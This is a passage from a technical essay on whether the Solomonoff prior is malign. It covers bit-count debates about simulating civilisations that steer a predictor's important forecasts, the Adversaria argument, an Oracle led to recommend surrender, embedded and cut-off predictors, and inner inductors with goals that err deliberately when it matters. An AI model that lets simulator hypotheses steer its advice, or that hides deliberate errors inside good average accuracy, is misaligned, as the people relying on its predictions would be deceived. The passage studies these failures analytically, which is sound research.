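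Christiano also suspected that Cohen underrated the civilisations' freedom to select users with a favourable reference machine and to use whatever prior over worlds they consider correct. Cohen said that he had given the civilisations the right prior without counting any bits for it, and that one could build a direct program on the same prior without much complication.

### Acting with a probability of 1 per cent

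The two decisions in Cohen's list take 20 bits together, so only about one civilisation in a million would try to mislead M's users. Christiano found this fraction surprisingly low, though not indefensible, and said that it depended on how many resources the attempt would take. He had already suggested that a civilisation could reduce its expected use of resources by deciding at random, with a probability of 1 per cent, whether to try to influence M or ignore it. This would divide both the resources it expects to use and its weight by 100, and the lower weight is a loss of log₂ 100, or about 7 bits.

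Cohen objected that the benefit falls along with the cost. Someone who thinks $100 is too much for a pair of shoes could arrange to buy them with a 1 per cent probability. The expected price is then $1, but the buyer gets the shoes only one time in a hundred.

Christiano answered that influence, unlike shoes, isn't proportional to weight. Suppose civilisations have 1,000 times the weight of the intended program. They then hold 99.9 per cent of the total. If they act only half the time, the odds fall to 500 to 1, and they still hold 99.8 per cent. In general, if the odds are r to 1 when they always act, and they act with probability q, their share is

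qr / (qr + 1).

With r = 1,000 and q = 1 per cent, the share is 10/11, or 91 per cent. The civilisations therefore keep about nine tenths of their influence while using a hundredth of the resources.

Cohen asked how a coin flip between two policies could be worth more than either of them. It can be, because the user of M doesn't see how the coin lands. M adds up the weights of all the histories that the random bits can produce, so its prediction depends on how often the civilisation acts across all of them. The value of a mixed policy is therefore not the average of the values of its parts. This assumes that the user's beliefs respond to the civilisation's policy, since otherwise the civilisation would have no reason to act.

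Christiano's arithmetic seems right, but it helps only civilisations that are already far ahead. If r is 1, acting only 1 per cent of the time instead of always cuts their share of the total from half to about 1 per cent. Christiano said the argument could fail if other civilisations were competing for the same sequence, or if some other program had much more weight than the intended one. Cohen's direct program would be such a program. Replacing the 20 bits for the two decisions with 7 lowers the civilisation's total from 81 bits to 68, which is still 38 too many.

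Cohen objected more broadly that Christiano kept using random choices to bridge gaps in the inhabitants' motives. The inhabitants guess how the output works and then act as if the guess were certain. They care 1 per cent about something and then, with a probability of 1 per cent, act as if they cared about nothing else. Cohen compared them to a gambler who can take 0.9 for certain or a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sensible gambler doesn't flip a coin to decide which payout to believe in. Each random choice may take only a few bits, but if most steps need one, the inhabitants' goals explain little of the result, and a program that produces it directly might be shorter. Ten bits is a small part of a 500-bit program but a third of Cohen's estimate for the direct one.

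### A program that searches for deliberate signals

Christiano's main answer to the estimates was that Cohen had compared a program that searches through worlds with one that doesn't. A program that relies on civilisations can also search through many worlds, look for a type of pattern that consequentialists could make if they wanted a program to find it, and print that pattern. It then doesn't have to simulate a single world and depend on its inhabitants to guess the right channel. This search replaces the first three steps in Cohen's list, which take 61 bits on his revised figures. It may also save most of the 15 bits for the decision to write, if nearly all the patterns it finds come from civilisations that made them on purpose.

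Cohen's program then has to define a data stream on which someone bases an important prediction, whereas Christiano's could look for the sequence that occurs most often, the one produced by the highest-energy experiments, or the strangest by some other measure. Christiano thought such a definition was extremely likely to be shorter, and had trouble imagining a version of Cohen's program without an obviously simpler counterpart.

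Cohen agreed that the search would save many bits compared with his first three steps. But he thought the program would have to look for patterns that consequentialists seem to have made, not just patterns they could have made. Several civilisations may also leave different signals, so the program needs a rule for choosing between them or combining those that agree. It also needs a rule for turning a physical mark into 0s and 1s. The two definitions may be similar, since the worlds with important predictions are plausibly the worlds with consequentialists.

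He also noticed a mistake in his first attempt at the comparison. A narrower category doesn't necessarily take more bits to define than a wider one. "Prime number" is probably simpler than "number with fewer than six factors", even though every prime has fewer than six factors. His "very preliminary" estimate was that the two programs are within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

With this estimate, the direct program's lead is no longer 51 bits and may disappear entirely. If the search for signals saves all the bits needed for the decision to write, and every civilisation that departs does so at the same step with the same false symbol, then M's probability for that symbol depends on the difference in length between the two programs and on the share of civilisations that depart.

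| Signal search compared with the direct program | Weight of the signal search to the direct program | False symbol if 1 in 32 civilisations departs | False symbol if 31 in 32 depart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits shorter | 32,768 to 1 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 8 bits shorter | 256 to 1 | 3.1% | 96.5% |
| 8 bits longer | 1 to 256 | 0.012% | 0.38% |
| 15 bits longer | 1 to 32,768 | 0.0001% | 0.003% |

If all 15 bits for the decision to write still counted, they would cancel the advantage of a signal search 15 bits shorter than the direct program. So disagreements about the length of two unwritten definitions, and about how many of those 15 bits still count, are enough to change the conclusion about whether civilisations control M's important predictions.

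The share of civilisations that depart from the true sequence matters as much as the description lengths. Cohen's 5 bits put this share at 1 in 32, so M gives the true symbol a probability of about 97 per cent even if civilisations hold nearly all of the weight. Christiano expects most civilisations to have some agenda and to distort their predictions eventually. Cohen's figure is low because he thinks inhabitants who try to influence their world's output will nearly always be trying to survive. He expects them to believe that someone is running their machine because its output matches real data, and that a false symbol would end the simulation. But Christiano's argument doesn't require anyone to run the machine, and a civilisation that exists only in somebody's reasoning about M has no simulation to preserve.

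## Whether belief in the simulators is an error of the prior

Cohen and Christiano argued about how much weight M gives to simulated civilisations. Even if that weight is large, it may be correct. A predictor whose observations really are simulated should expect whoever runs the simulation to interfere.

Wyeth has taken both sides of this question, using two imaginary worlds. In Predictoria, somebody uses M to make an important decision. Adversaria is another computable world, with simple laws, where intelligent life has spread everywhere. Its inhabitants simulate many worlds, including Predictoria, from the viewpoint of the decision-makers in them, and change each simulation just after a pivotal moment. If a predictor in Predictoria assigns high probability to being in such a simulation, it will predict these changes. People who rely on it may then avoid whatever they think the simulators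 would punish, even though nobody in the real Predictoria would punish them.

His earlier view was that M's inferences are correct, so its probabilities should be accurate. If M gives the simulation significant probability, we should too. It would then be sensible to take the simulators' wishes into account in our decisions, and their influence on M would not be an attack.

### Adversaria's physics against a pointer

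The computer engineer Wei Dai, replying to an earlier post by Wyeth, compared the two hypotheses in bits. He assumed that both worlds have the same laws P and differ only in their starting conditions. Writing K(a | b) for the complexity of a when b is given, the lengths are

real Predictoria: K(P) + K(its start | P) + K(pointer to the planet | the rest)

simulated Predictoria: K(P) + K(Adversaria's start | P) + K(pointer to the simulation | the rest).

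Adversaria's computers and plans add nothing to the description length, because they develop from its starting conditions. Dai concluded that if the two totals are about equal and Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, the simulations together far outweigh the real planet.

A trillion is about 2^40, so the simulations could have a lead of up to 40 bits, depending on their addresses. If each simulation is a full-sized replica with a 288-bit address, like the camera's in the earlier comparison, together they weigh as much as one simulation with a 248-bit address. But if the simulators have already put one simulation at a 25-bit address, a trillion replicas at 288 bits add almost nothing to its weight. Wyeth told a commenter that a trillion simulations certainly don't get a trillion times the weight of one. That is right if the simulators have already used their best address, but not for Dai's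 replicas.

Dai also suggested that the simulators can maintain their weight indefinitely by stopping the simulation after each intervention and starting a new one from the untouched history of Predictoria. This can't work forever, because the total weight of future departures tends to zero however often the simulators restart. Wyeth reaches the same conclusion by arguing that departure times with short descriptions are rare, but adds that fear of Adversaria could influence Predictoria for many years before it fades.

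He then reduces the problem to whether a description of Adversaria's physics is longer than a pointer to the predictor in Predictoria. He had originally dismissed the argument because Adversaria's inhabitants also have to specify the planet. But they only care about decision-makers, so the anthropic update gives them most of that pointer without extra bits, while the intended hypothesis has to specify all of it.

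He doesn't know which is longer, but he argues that the pointer can't be much longer than the physics. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so its laws contain a short definition of intelligence, which makes the predictor easy to point to. An honest program could therefore include Adversaria's laws and use its inhabitants as a model of what to look for in Predictoria. This is Cohen's direct program, except that it takes its definition of intelligence from an alien world. If extracting the model takes 20 bits, Adversaria can lead the honest program by at most about 20 bits, rather than a possible hundreds. A 20-bit lead would still give Adversaria odds of about a million to one.

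### Surprise at being a predictor

Wyeth changed his mind at a conference on the theory of agents at Carnegie Mellon University, where Sam Eisenstat, a researcher in the field, explained the argument to him differently. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of our universe. But M models its observations as a string of symbols that some program prints, with no built-in assumption that the string will reach a predictor inside the program's world. The intended hypothesis therefore needs bits to encode a fact that we knew before we made any observations.

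Suppose that one place in 2^60 in our world feeds a predictor, and that addresses are otherwise equally long. Someone who already knows that the observations reach a predictor can ignore all the other places, which makes the intended hypothesis 60 bits shorter. The same knowledge hardly shortens the Adversaria hypothesis, because Adversaria's inhabitants already simulate only what predictors see. If Adversaria leads by 40 bits under M (odds of about a trillion to one in favour of the simulators), it trails by 20 bits given this knowledge (about a million to one against them).

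Wyeth argues that if M knew everything we know, we would have no reason to distrust its belief in simulators. But part of that belief comes from the low probability M assigns to being a predictor, which we don't find improbable. He compares this to an argument for intelligent design, addressed to someone who thinks that minds exist outside the physical world. The argument is that you were unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the world and wanted you in it, and you should find out what He wants. Wyeth used to expect that Solomonoff induction would reject this argument by Occam's razor. He now thinks that it gives the argument more weight than we might.

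The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had earlier given a similar diagnosis in terms of bridge rules. She calls an agent "Cartesian" if its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions. Such a hypothesis needs both the laws of physics and a bridge rule, which is the code that determines which features of the world appear as the agent's inputs. In the earlier comparison, the bridge rule for the real camera took 400 of the intended program's 500 bits, while the simulators' output channel took only 25.

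She illustrates this with a being whom seven wizards summon to save their world. The being works out the laws of that world, and the idea of a simulation doesn't explain those laws any better. But it explains very well why the being is the summoned saviour rather than a milkmaid or some sea water, since simulators would be interested in the saviour's point of view. A milkmaid in the same world has much less reason to believe in simulators, because nobody would bother to deceive her. An AI and its user could therefore agree about all of physics and still disagree about what will happen tomorrow.

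Kosoy doesn't think that belief in simulators is always a mistake. Suppose a theory of what simulators like to simulate predicted the exact value of the fine-structure constant, which nobody can derive from anything more basic. That would be real evidence for simulators, and it would count equally for the saviour and the milkmaid. She objects to a belief in simulators that rests only on which person one is.

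Kosoy's remedy is infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the physical world and need no bridge rules. She says that it removes the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses but doesn't eliminate them. Christiano agreed that it removes one advantage but doubted that this was enough, because simulators also benefit from concentrating on influential predictors. He thought that a method that refuses to act when plausible hypotheses disagree would need the benign hypothesis to be within about 30 bits of the malign one. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could still explain better than a benign one once only the laws of physics were left to explain.

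If a hypothesis doesn't have to pick out a predictor, restricting it to important predictors doesn't shorten its description. However, Christiano pointed out that the problem may come back if the agent's goal depends on its experiences, for example if it has to learn what a person wants by observing them. Kosoy suspects that agents without bridge rules who live in the same world would come to agree, but she has not proved it.

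### What Adversaria would need

Even if M overrates simulators, Adversaria has to exist as a short program and its inhabitants have to do their part. Wyeth lists the requirements:

- Adversaria must have a short description.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program had to spell out what intelligence is, it could use that description to point straight at the predictor, and Adversaria would be superfluous.
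- It must probably evolve fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. (He credits this point to Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents.)
- The inhabitants must care very much about influencing worlds that they can never touch. He suspects that this would be a philosophical mistake.
- They must have a lot of computing power to spare.
- They may have to coordinate with rival simulators. No computable world can compute M, so the rivals may find it hard to reason about one another.

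Predictoria must also be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria will need far more simulations to include it. It must be able to reason about Adversaria, which it can probably do only approximately.

The requirement of early evolution looks weaker than the rest, because the inhabitants can wait for a late time that has a short description, as in the example of a start at unit 2^66. Several of the other requirements add a smaller penalty than they seem to. If only one civilisation in ten cares enough, one in ten of those has the computing power, and one in ten of those manages to coordinate, the three requirements together add about 10 bits. That penalty would halve a 20-bit lead for Adversaria but would hardly affect a 200-bit lead.

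One commenter objected that nobody can know what simulators want, because the hypothesis that we live in a simulation is compatible with any set of values. Wyeth replied that if one Adversaria has most of the weight, M predicts that world's values. If there are several, their values may still have enough in common to influence M in the same direction.

His guess is that M probably isn't malign "in practice". He thinks that even an Adversaria that meets every requirement wouldn't start far ahead of the alternatives, and that it loses probability over time. He also notes that no robot can run M itself, and that the argument may or may not apply to an approximation. He doesn't add up any bits to reach this guess, so it is about as well supported as Christiano's opposite guess.

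### The same argument with copies instead of bits

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi thinks the discussion of Solomonoff induction is a distraction. He imagines an honest and extremely intelligent machine, the Oracle, which predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity is in a dispute with neighbouring aliens and asks the Oracle whether humanity's president will, in ten years, approve of having gone to war or of having given in. By any normal calculation humanity would win the war, and the aliens' demands are unjust.

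The Oracle reasons that a simulation containing only itself and its observations would take very few resources to run. For every real decision of this kind there could be millions of simulated ones, so it concludes that it is probably in a simulation. The simulators' likely purpose is to influence real Oracles that reason in the same way. Human values happen to be unusual among civilisations and the aliens' values are more common, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. The Oracle therefore expects them to show it a satisfied president if it recommends giving in and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war, so it predicts that giving in will turn out better.

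In a finite universe, this argument works without program lengths. If there are a million simulated Oracles for each real one, the odds of being simulated are a million to one. In an infinite universe, there may be infinitely many of both, and then counting them doesn't give the odds. Matolcsi instead weights each universe by the simplicity of its description, and each moment within it by how easy that moment is to specify. He finds the second weighting "very wacky". A friend who accepts it told him that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have benefited our souls, because it made us easier to specify.

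This measure again depends on all the quantities from the earlier comparisons, including the simulators' physics and the address of the simulation. Matolcsi says that it doesn't matter whether life can arise in extremely simple machines, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. This removes the dependence on their physics, because the two descriptions of physics cancel. A million simulations at ordinary addresses then lead by 20 bits, or by 10 if only one civilisation in a thousand runs them.

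Like Yudkowsky's distant superintelligence, Matolcsi's simulators therefore need numbers, and everything depends on how many simulations they can afford and would choose to run.

His version also doesn't depend on the error Wyeth diagnoses. The Oracle knows that it is a predictor, but so is every copy of it, so this knowledge doesn't favour the real Oracle over the simulated ones. Even if the prior no longer gave a low probability to a predictor running inside a robot, the Oracle could still conclude from the number of copies that it is probably simulated.

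Matolcsi doesn't regard that conclusion as an error. He believes he was probably in a small simulation while writing the post, because simulators would be especially interested in people who think about simulations. He gives a decent chance to seeing a message of thanks in the sky before the simulation ends. Yet he wouldn't accept a $100 bet from a friend on the message appearing, because the money would be worthless in a simulation that is about to end but useful in the real world.

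He therefore blames the question that people put to the Oracle. They asked for a probability, but a decision should also depend on how much is at stake in each case. In the real world, the dispute affects large parts of a universe, while a cheap simulation contains very little that anyone could win or lose. Suppose the odds of being simulated are r to 1, giving in loses value V in the real world, and the simulators reward it with value R in each simulation. Then giving in is worthwhile only if

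r × R > V.

If r is a million and V is a trillion, R must exceed a million. An empty simulation that shows a contented president provides far less than that. The simulators could provide more by giving the simulated people resources from their own universe, and Matolcsi accepts that some simulations may be big enough to matter. But the simulators would then have to give up some of their own resources instead of only showing a false picture.

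Christiano made a related suggestion to Kosoy that malign hypotheses may dominate an agent's beliefs about what it will see next without dominating its decisions, if the agent judges its policies by their consequences for things it values.

### Could the predictor refuse to be influenced?

The simulators only gain if what they do changes the beliefs of someone in Predictoria. Their actions affect M automatically, because their world is one of the programs in its sum. An AI that reasons about M cannot run Adversaria to see what the simulators print, so it has to estimate what such civilisations would do. If its estimate stays the same whether or not a civilisation runs the simulation, that civilisation gains nothing from running it, and an AI that understands this should expect fewer simulations. Matolcsi thinks that reasonable guesses about likely simulators are enough for the argument. Such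 guesses may be enough to frighten the AI, but they give the simulators a reason to run the simulation only if they depend on what the simulators actually choose.

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggested a defence based on this incentive. Simulators will manipulate a predictor's beliefs only if the predictor would then do what they want. A predictor known to refuse is a poor target, so it can conclude that nobody is simulating it for that purpose. People recommend the same policy of refusal against blackmail.

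The defence has some merit even for M, because the policy of M's users can affect M's predictions. If Predictoria would never give in, the inhabitants of Adversaria who foresee this will choose another target. The program that contains them then prints some other world's observations and no longer contributes to the sum for Predictoria.

A second commenter replied that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can decide to refuse anything, and that the model comes from the prior. The agent's model of the world starts to predict that most available actions will end in disaster, and nothing marks the prediction as coming from a malign hypothesis. The first commenter tried to express refusal as a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if one's own decision procedure gave a different output, but neither of them could define it precisely.

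The second commenter seems to be right about a user who sees only M's probabilities. A water authority that ignored every flood warning would be safe from the simulators but unprepared for real floods. To ignore warnings selectively, it would need to know which part of M's forecast comes from Adversaria. The policy might work for an agent that can inspect its hypotheses.

Another exchange concerned acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can't communicate and rely on predicting each other. Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the best effects, and Wyeth argued that an agent who follows it won't make such bargains with worlds it doesn't believe it inhabits. A commenter answered that simulators can get the agent to obey without such a bargain. If 99.9 per cent of the agent's copies are in simulations that reward obedience, then obeying probably causes a reward,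 so causal decision theory recommends it.

The commenter added that updateless decision theory doesn't help either. It chooses one policy in advance for all situations, based on how well the policy does across all the worlds in the prior. An updateless agent won't think it is probably in a simulation, but it will care too much about what happens in Adversaria. If the prior gives Adversaria a million times too much weight, the agent's values will be wrong by that factor, just as the probabilities of an agent that updates would be.

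Wyeth replied that the agent can learn, because a hypothesis is ruled out when the reward it predicts doesn't arrive. He noted that threats may last longer than promises, because an obedient agent never finds out whether the punishment was real. The commenter pointed out that the agent may learn from a broken promise too late, for instance if it had to build a copy of the alien mind and hand over all power to it to earn the reward. The log-loss bound has the same weakness.

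### Predictors that belong to the world they predict

If the error comes from M's ignorance of its own place in the world, a theory that puts the predictor inside its hypotheses might repair it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth expected this to work. M's guarantees hold in every computable world, so malign agents can't keep their influence there in the long run. The guarantees fail in worlds that contain another copy of M or that react to its predictions. Those worlds are a problem even without malign agents, and Wentworth thought that solving it would also remove the agents' influence. Christiano disagreed. He thought that a malign agent could wait for an important decision about which the predictor gets no feedback in time, and that changing the mathematics of self-reference wouldn't prevent this.

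AIXI predicts its observations but treats its actions as free choices from outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tries the most direct repair, a variant called joint AIXI that uses the universal distribution to predict actions and observations together, as if the same rules produced both. But AIXI calculates the best action rather than drawing one from its beliefs, which makes its behaviour harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses. The paper finds hardly any useful guarantees about the sequence of actions, and for learning the joint distribution it assumes the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

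*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further by enlarging the set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a universe, a program that generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. For the agent to learn, the true universe must be among its hypotheses, a condition called the grain of truth. Ordinary Solomonoff induction fails this condition when the universe contains an agent that uses it to plan, because no program can compute such an agent. The paper therefore gives its programs an oracle that answers questions about the predictor itself, of the form "After history h, is the probability of the bit b greater than p?" The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p.

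The random answers prevent paradoxes. The paper illustrates this with an older device, the reflective oracle, which answers similar questions about any program. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will print 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Neither "yes" nor "no" can be correct. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and there is no contradiction. The paper proves that an oracle for the predictor also exists, and that the predictor's forecasts converge to the truth in every universe in the enlarged class, including those with agents who use the same predictor.

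This closes the gap that Wentworth pointed to in the guarantees, but it doesn't seem to remove the malign hypotheses. For the version with reflective oracles, the paper bounds the total loss by −log w, where w is the true universe's prior weight. This is the same bound as before, and it still doesn't restrict when a malign program can cause the loss. Bridge rules are also still needed, because a universe's program has to print one sequence of actions and observations, and so has to specify which events in that universe are the agent's. The prior weights universes by program length and gives no bonus to those that contain the predictor.

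The programs now have to predict the agent's actions, which could favour the true universe. If the agent and its environment share an algorithm, one program for both is shorter than two. For example, if the agent's policy takes 200 bits, its environment 250, and a joint description 300, the joint description saves 150 bits. The paper proves that, for any number of bits, there is a policy and an environment whose joint description saves more. But simulators who run a copy of the agent also get its actions right, so the saving needn't favour the true universe over Adversaria.

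The oracle might even help the simulators. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the inhabitants of a computable world can't calculate what M predicts, which is one of the difficulties Wyeth lists. The enlarged class contains worlds whose laws can use the oracle. If the inhabitants of such a world could access it, they could query it about the predictor they want to deceive.

Embedded agents may also be easier to threaten, because they follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. An ordinary AIXI with a dogmatic prior obeys because it expects punishment for disobeying. An embedded agent can also treat its own disobedience as evidence that it has been living in a bad universe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best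 response. The proof constructs these beliefs for the purpose, so it doesn't show that a simplicity prior would give them significant weight.

The paper's agents are uncomputable, and they need to share an oracle to predict one another consistently. According to the paper, any version a computer could run will probably lose the grain of truth, and how much of the predictor's accuracy would remain is an open question.

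## Predictors with limits on program length and running time

No computer can run M or the embedded predictors of the previous section, but one can run the first k programs for k steps each and add up the weights of those that have printed the observation prefix. This sum rises towards M as k grows, but no algorithm can determine how far below M it is at a given k. One way to get a guarantee is to fix limits on the programs in advance and prove a result about those within the limits.

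Limits on program length and running time rule out hypotheses that contain a universe, since no feasible computation does. They do not settle the dispute about simulated civilisations, because the intended hypothesis, as defined so far, also contains a universe.

### Cut-off induction

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, studies a predictor that considers only programs of N bits and stops each run after T steps. All 2^N programs start with the same weight, 2^(−N). This seems to remove the preference for short programs, but *From SLT to AIT* explains why it survives. A program that needs only l bits can fill the other N − l with garbage that the machine ignores. There are 2^(N−l) ways to do this, so the copies together weigh

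2^(N−l) × 2^(−N) = 2^(−l),

the same weight as in M.

Bushnaq's programs output probabilities rather than definite symbols. A program that outputs definite symbols is eliminated at its first mistake. Without a length limit, some longer program would contain the same rule plus a list of corrections, but that list may not fit within the N-bit limit.

The error bound follows as it did for M. Let q be any program within the limits, and let q(x) be the probability it gives to the whole observed sequence x. The predictor gives x the average of all the programs' probabilities, and the copies of q alone contribute 2^(−l)q(x) to that average. Taking logarithms gives

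log loss of cut-off induction ≤ l + log loss of q.

M's bound refers to the program that generates the data, while the bound for cut-off induction refers to the best program within the length and time limits, which may keep making small errors. Suppose that program is 300 bits long and gives each true symbol a probability of 0.9993, which loses 0.001 bits per symbol. After a million symbols it has lost 1,000 bits, so the bound is 1,300 bits. Cut-off induction can then give the true symbol a probability as low as one in a million at most 65 times, compared with 15 times if the 300-bit program lost nothing. The bound keeps rising as the record gets longer.

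Changing the reference machine adds the length of an interpreter to the bound, as before, and also increases running time. Bushnaq cites a result that a program running for t steps on one machine needs on the order of t log t steps on another. This matters only if T is tight, when a good predictor may fit within T on one machine but not on the other. The limits also don't exclude machine V, which prints a deceptive sequence after reading a single bit.

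A copy-then-depart program stays within the time limit because a counter takes almost no time to run. The length limit N could exclude some of these programs. If the honest program has 300 bits and N is 320, a departure that takes 29 bits to specify doesn't fit. But whoever chooses N doesn't know the length of the honest program, and an N that is too small excludes the honest program as well. With N = 320 there are about 10^96 programs to run, so cut-off induction is computable only in principle.

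### Charging for running time

Cut-off induction gives a program that needs T steps the same weight as one of the same length that needs ten. The speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, favours fast programs. In a simple variant, a program of l bits that takes t steps to print the observations has the weight 2^(−l)/t. Dividing by t has the same effect as adding log₂ t bits to the program's length, or one bit for every doubling of the running time.

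In the invented figures from the comparison between a camera and a civilisation, the intended program takes 500 bits, and the civilisation's takes 435 if the choice of target takes 300. Suppose that simulating our world up to the camera's recording takes 2^400 steps, or about 10^120. The civilisation simulates 2^50 worlds of this size to find the important predictions, and its own world needs 2^10 steps for every step its computers carry out, so its program takes 2^460 steps. A third program predicts the camera honestly using the kind of approximations working scientists use. It takes 700 bits but needs only 2^40 steps.

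| Program | Length in bits | Charge for time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of our world, reading the camera | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Civilisation that searches 2^50 worlds | 435 | 460 | 895 |
| Honest approximation | 700 | 40 | 740 |

Without the penalty, the civilisation is 65 bits ahead of the simulation of our world and 265 bits ahead of the approximation. With the penalty, it is 5 bits ahead of the simulation and 155 bits behind the approximation.

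This result is fragile, though, because the inhabitants might predict the camera with approximations of their own instead of simulating anything. If their world reaches that stage within 2^200 steps, their total is 635 bits, which puts them ahead again. A logarithmic penalty on running time is mild, since the entire history of a universe adds only 400 bits (50 bytes). A strict limit of 2^100 steps would exclude the civilisation in both versions, but also the faithful simulation of our world. Neither the penalty nor the limit guards against a program that copies the honest approximation and departs from it near step one million, which takes 29 extra bits and hardly any extra time.

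### Approximations inside approximations

The blogger nostalgebraist, who objected that simulators would have to simulate themselves, also thinks that running time undermines Christiano's argument. People who need predictions by a deadline will choose a method that favours fast programs. A civilisation's world is simple but slow to run, so such a method gives it almost no weight, and its inhabitants gain nothing by writing to their output channel.

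A commenter doubted that every practical method favours speed, because physicists accept theories whose consequences take enormous computation to work out. The commenter agreed that a predictor that wasted no computation would be safe, because no reasoner inside it could predict better than the rival hypotheses. The methods people actually build are far less efficient.

nostalgebraist's deeper objection concerns what the inhabitants know. They can't compute M, so they have to model a user who approximates it. That user's hypotheses include worlds whose inhabitants model a still coarser approximation, and so on down. What the inhabitants at each level do depends on the level below. If everyone had M exactly, the predictor inside the simulation would be the same as the one outside, and one consistent solution would cover all the levels. With approximations there is a long series of different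 predictors, and nobody has shown whether it settles down or whether the errors grow until the lowest levels have nothing to do with M.

Discussions of the malign prior usually ignore these errors as a harmless idealisation. nostalgebraist compares this to ignoring the viscosity of air. Viscosity is tiny, but it creates a thin layer of slow air around an aircraft's wing, and a theory that omits this layer gives badly wrong values for the forces on the wing. In problems of this type, the result as the effect shrinks towards zero is completely different from the result with no effect. Unlike a calculation of airflow, an approximation to M cannot be made as accurate as one likes, because there is no computable way to check how close it is.

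The best reply is that people often handle self-reference with crude models. A chess program has to account for an opponent who is anticipating the program's own moves. Some programs limit this by simulating random moves for both sides beyond a certain depth, and they still find good moves. The commenter added that M's uncomputability isn't essential to the argument, because a finite set of programs that all halt could still include worlds with clever agents.

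Another commenter suggested that the inhabitants could skip the levels. Suppose several people each receive different measurements of a pyramid and have to find its volume. Anyone good at geometry can work out which of them has enough information without simulating their thoughts. Inhabitants who understand what kinds of worlds are common might likewise reason straight to the outcome in which everyone plays as well as possible.

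A critic also argued that a message through one of the previous section's reflective oracles would turn into noise, because if the inhabitants do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, only a coin flip is consistent. If they do what it predicts, many answers are consistent and nothing determines which one the oracle gives. The reply was that if only 2 out of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, the oracle has conveyed 99 bits. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the inhabitants would want either of the two remaining actions.

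nostalgebraist seems to be right that one can't simply assume the inhabitants know M and call the difference negligible. The replies make it plausible that they could know enough to influence it. But the chess example works because random play happens to be a usable guide to who is winning, which programmers can check by playing games. Nobody has a corresponding check for a predictor several simulations down, and both sides in the discussion said that they would need a formal model to go further.

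Participants in the discussion came closest to agreeing on the deceivers' motives. If everybody lives in some computable world and is unsure which one, then the deceivers use a universal prior too. A civilisation that decides to manipulate others should expect civilisations that reason the same way to manipulate it, and all of them would do better if none did. This protects M's users only if naive predictors are rare, since a world full of powerful, naive predictors would still be worth manipulating.

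### An inductor with aims of its own

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposed cut-off induction as a solution. The commenter saw no reason to expect trouble from it, because it is computable in principle and can't lose more than l bits relative to any efficient l-bit predictor.

A critic replied that a time limit usually excludes programs that simulate our universe, because doing so takes an extraordinary amount of computation. The remaining programs therefore don't correspond to scientific hypotheses in the usual sense. Cut-off induction works only because it searches by brute force through a huge number of programs until it finds one that predicts well, and the critic expected that program to be another, more efficient inductor. That inductor might have a more sensible prior than M, but it might also have goals, and no theorem rules this out.

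The defender was content with any program that predicts well, and pointed out that most of science is approximation. The defender also doubted that an inductor would win, arguing that an inductor that finds and runs a good predictor is longer than the predictor alone. The critic answered that in a moderately complex world, a description of the world can easily be longer than one of an inductor that learns about it.

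Both claims can be true, depending on how well the inner inductor learns. Suppose the best direct predictor uses 100,000 bits to store its knowledge of the world, while the inductor is 2,000 bits long and learns the same things from the observations. If the inductor's prior is no better than that of cut-off induction, it loses about 100,000 bits while learning. Its length and losses then total 102,000 bits, which is 2,000 more than the direct predictor's total. If a better prior reduces the loss to 60,000 bits, the inductor's total is 62,000, which is 38,000 less than the direct predictor's. The inductor can't achieve this smaller loss by brute force, because it has only T steps, while cut-off induction runs 2^N programs for up to T steps each.

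The defender relied on the error bounds to exclude inductors with goals. The critic didn't see how the bounds could do this, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining it. An inductor with goals can predict extremely well on average, keep its error far below the bound, and make its few deliberate errors only when they matter.

The critic is right about this. The L/d limit allows 5,000 errors of 20 bits here, and they can come at any time. The problem is worse with programs that output probabilities, because a false prediction no longer eliminates them. If the inductor gives a true symbol a probability of 2^(−20), it loses 20 bits of its lead, so with a lead of 38,000 bits it could do this 1,900 times before the direct predictor caught up.

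However, the relevant competitor may be an honest inductor with the same prior. If the honest inductor is only 50 bits longer than the inductor with goals, it takes over after three such errors. If it is shorter, the inductor with goals never leads. So the outcome again depends on how many bits the goals add or save, which neither commenter estimated. The defender did concede a different weakness, that a program on real hardware might try to trick the machine it runs on instead of only printing predictions.

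### Convergence or computability

The philosopher Sven Neth argues that advocates of Solomonoff induction answer two objections with replies that conflict. Critics object that the predictions depend on the reference machine, and advocates reply that the universal priors of all machines converge as data come in. Critics also object that M isn't computable, to which advocates reply that computers can approximate it.

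The convergence reply rests on a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two probability distributions agree on which events have probability zero, their forecasts will eventually merge with probability one under either distribution. Universal priors meet this condition because each is at least a constant fraction of every other.

Computable approximations needn't meet this condition. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. These sequences can differ between two approximations, so one may give positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out. By a theorem of the philosophers Nielsen and Stewart, the first must then give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they share more evidence.

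Suppose computing a sequence takes twice as many steps as one cut-off induction predictor allows, and no faster program predicts the sequence better than guessing. A second predictor with a large enough time limit learns the sequence, while the first always gives each symbol a probability of about one half.

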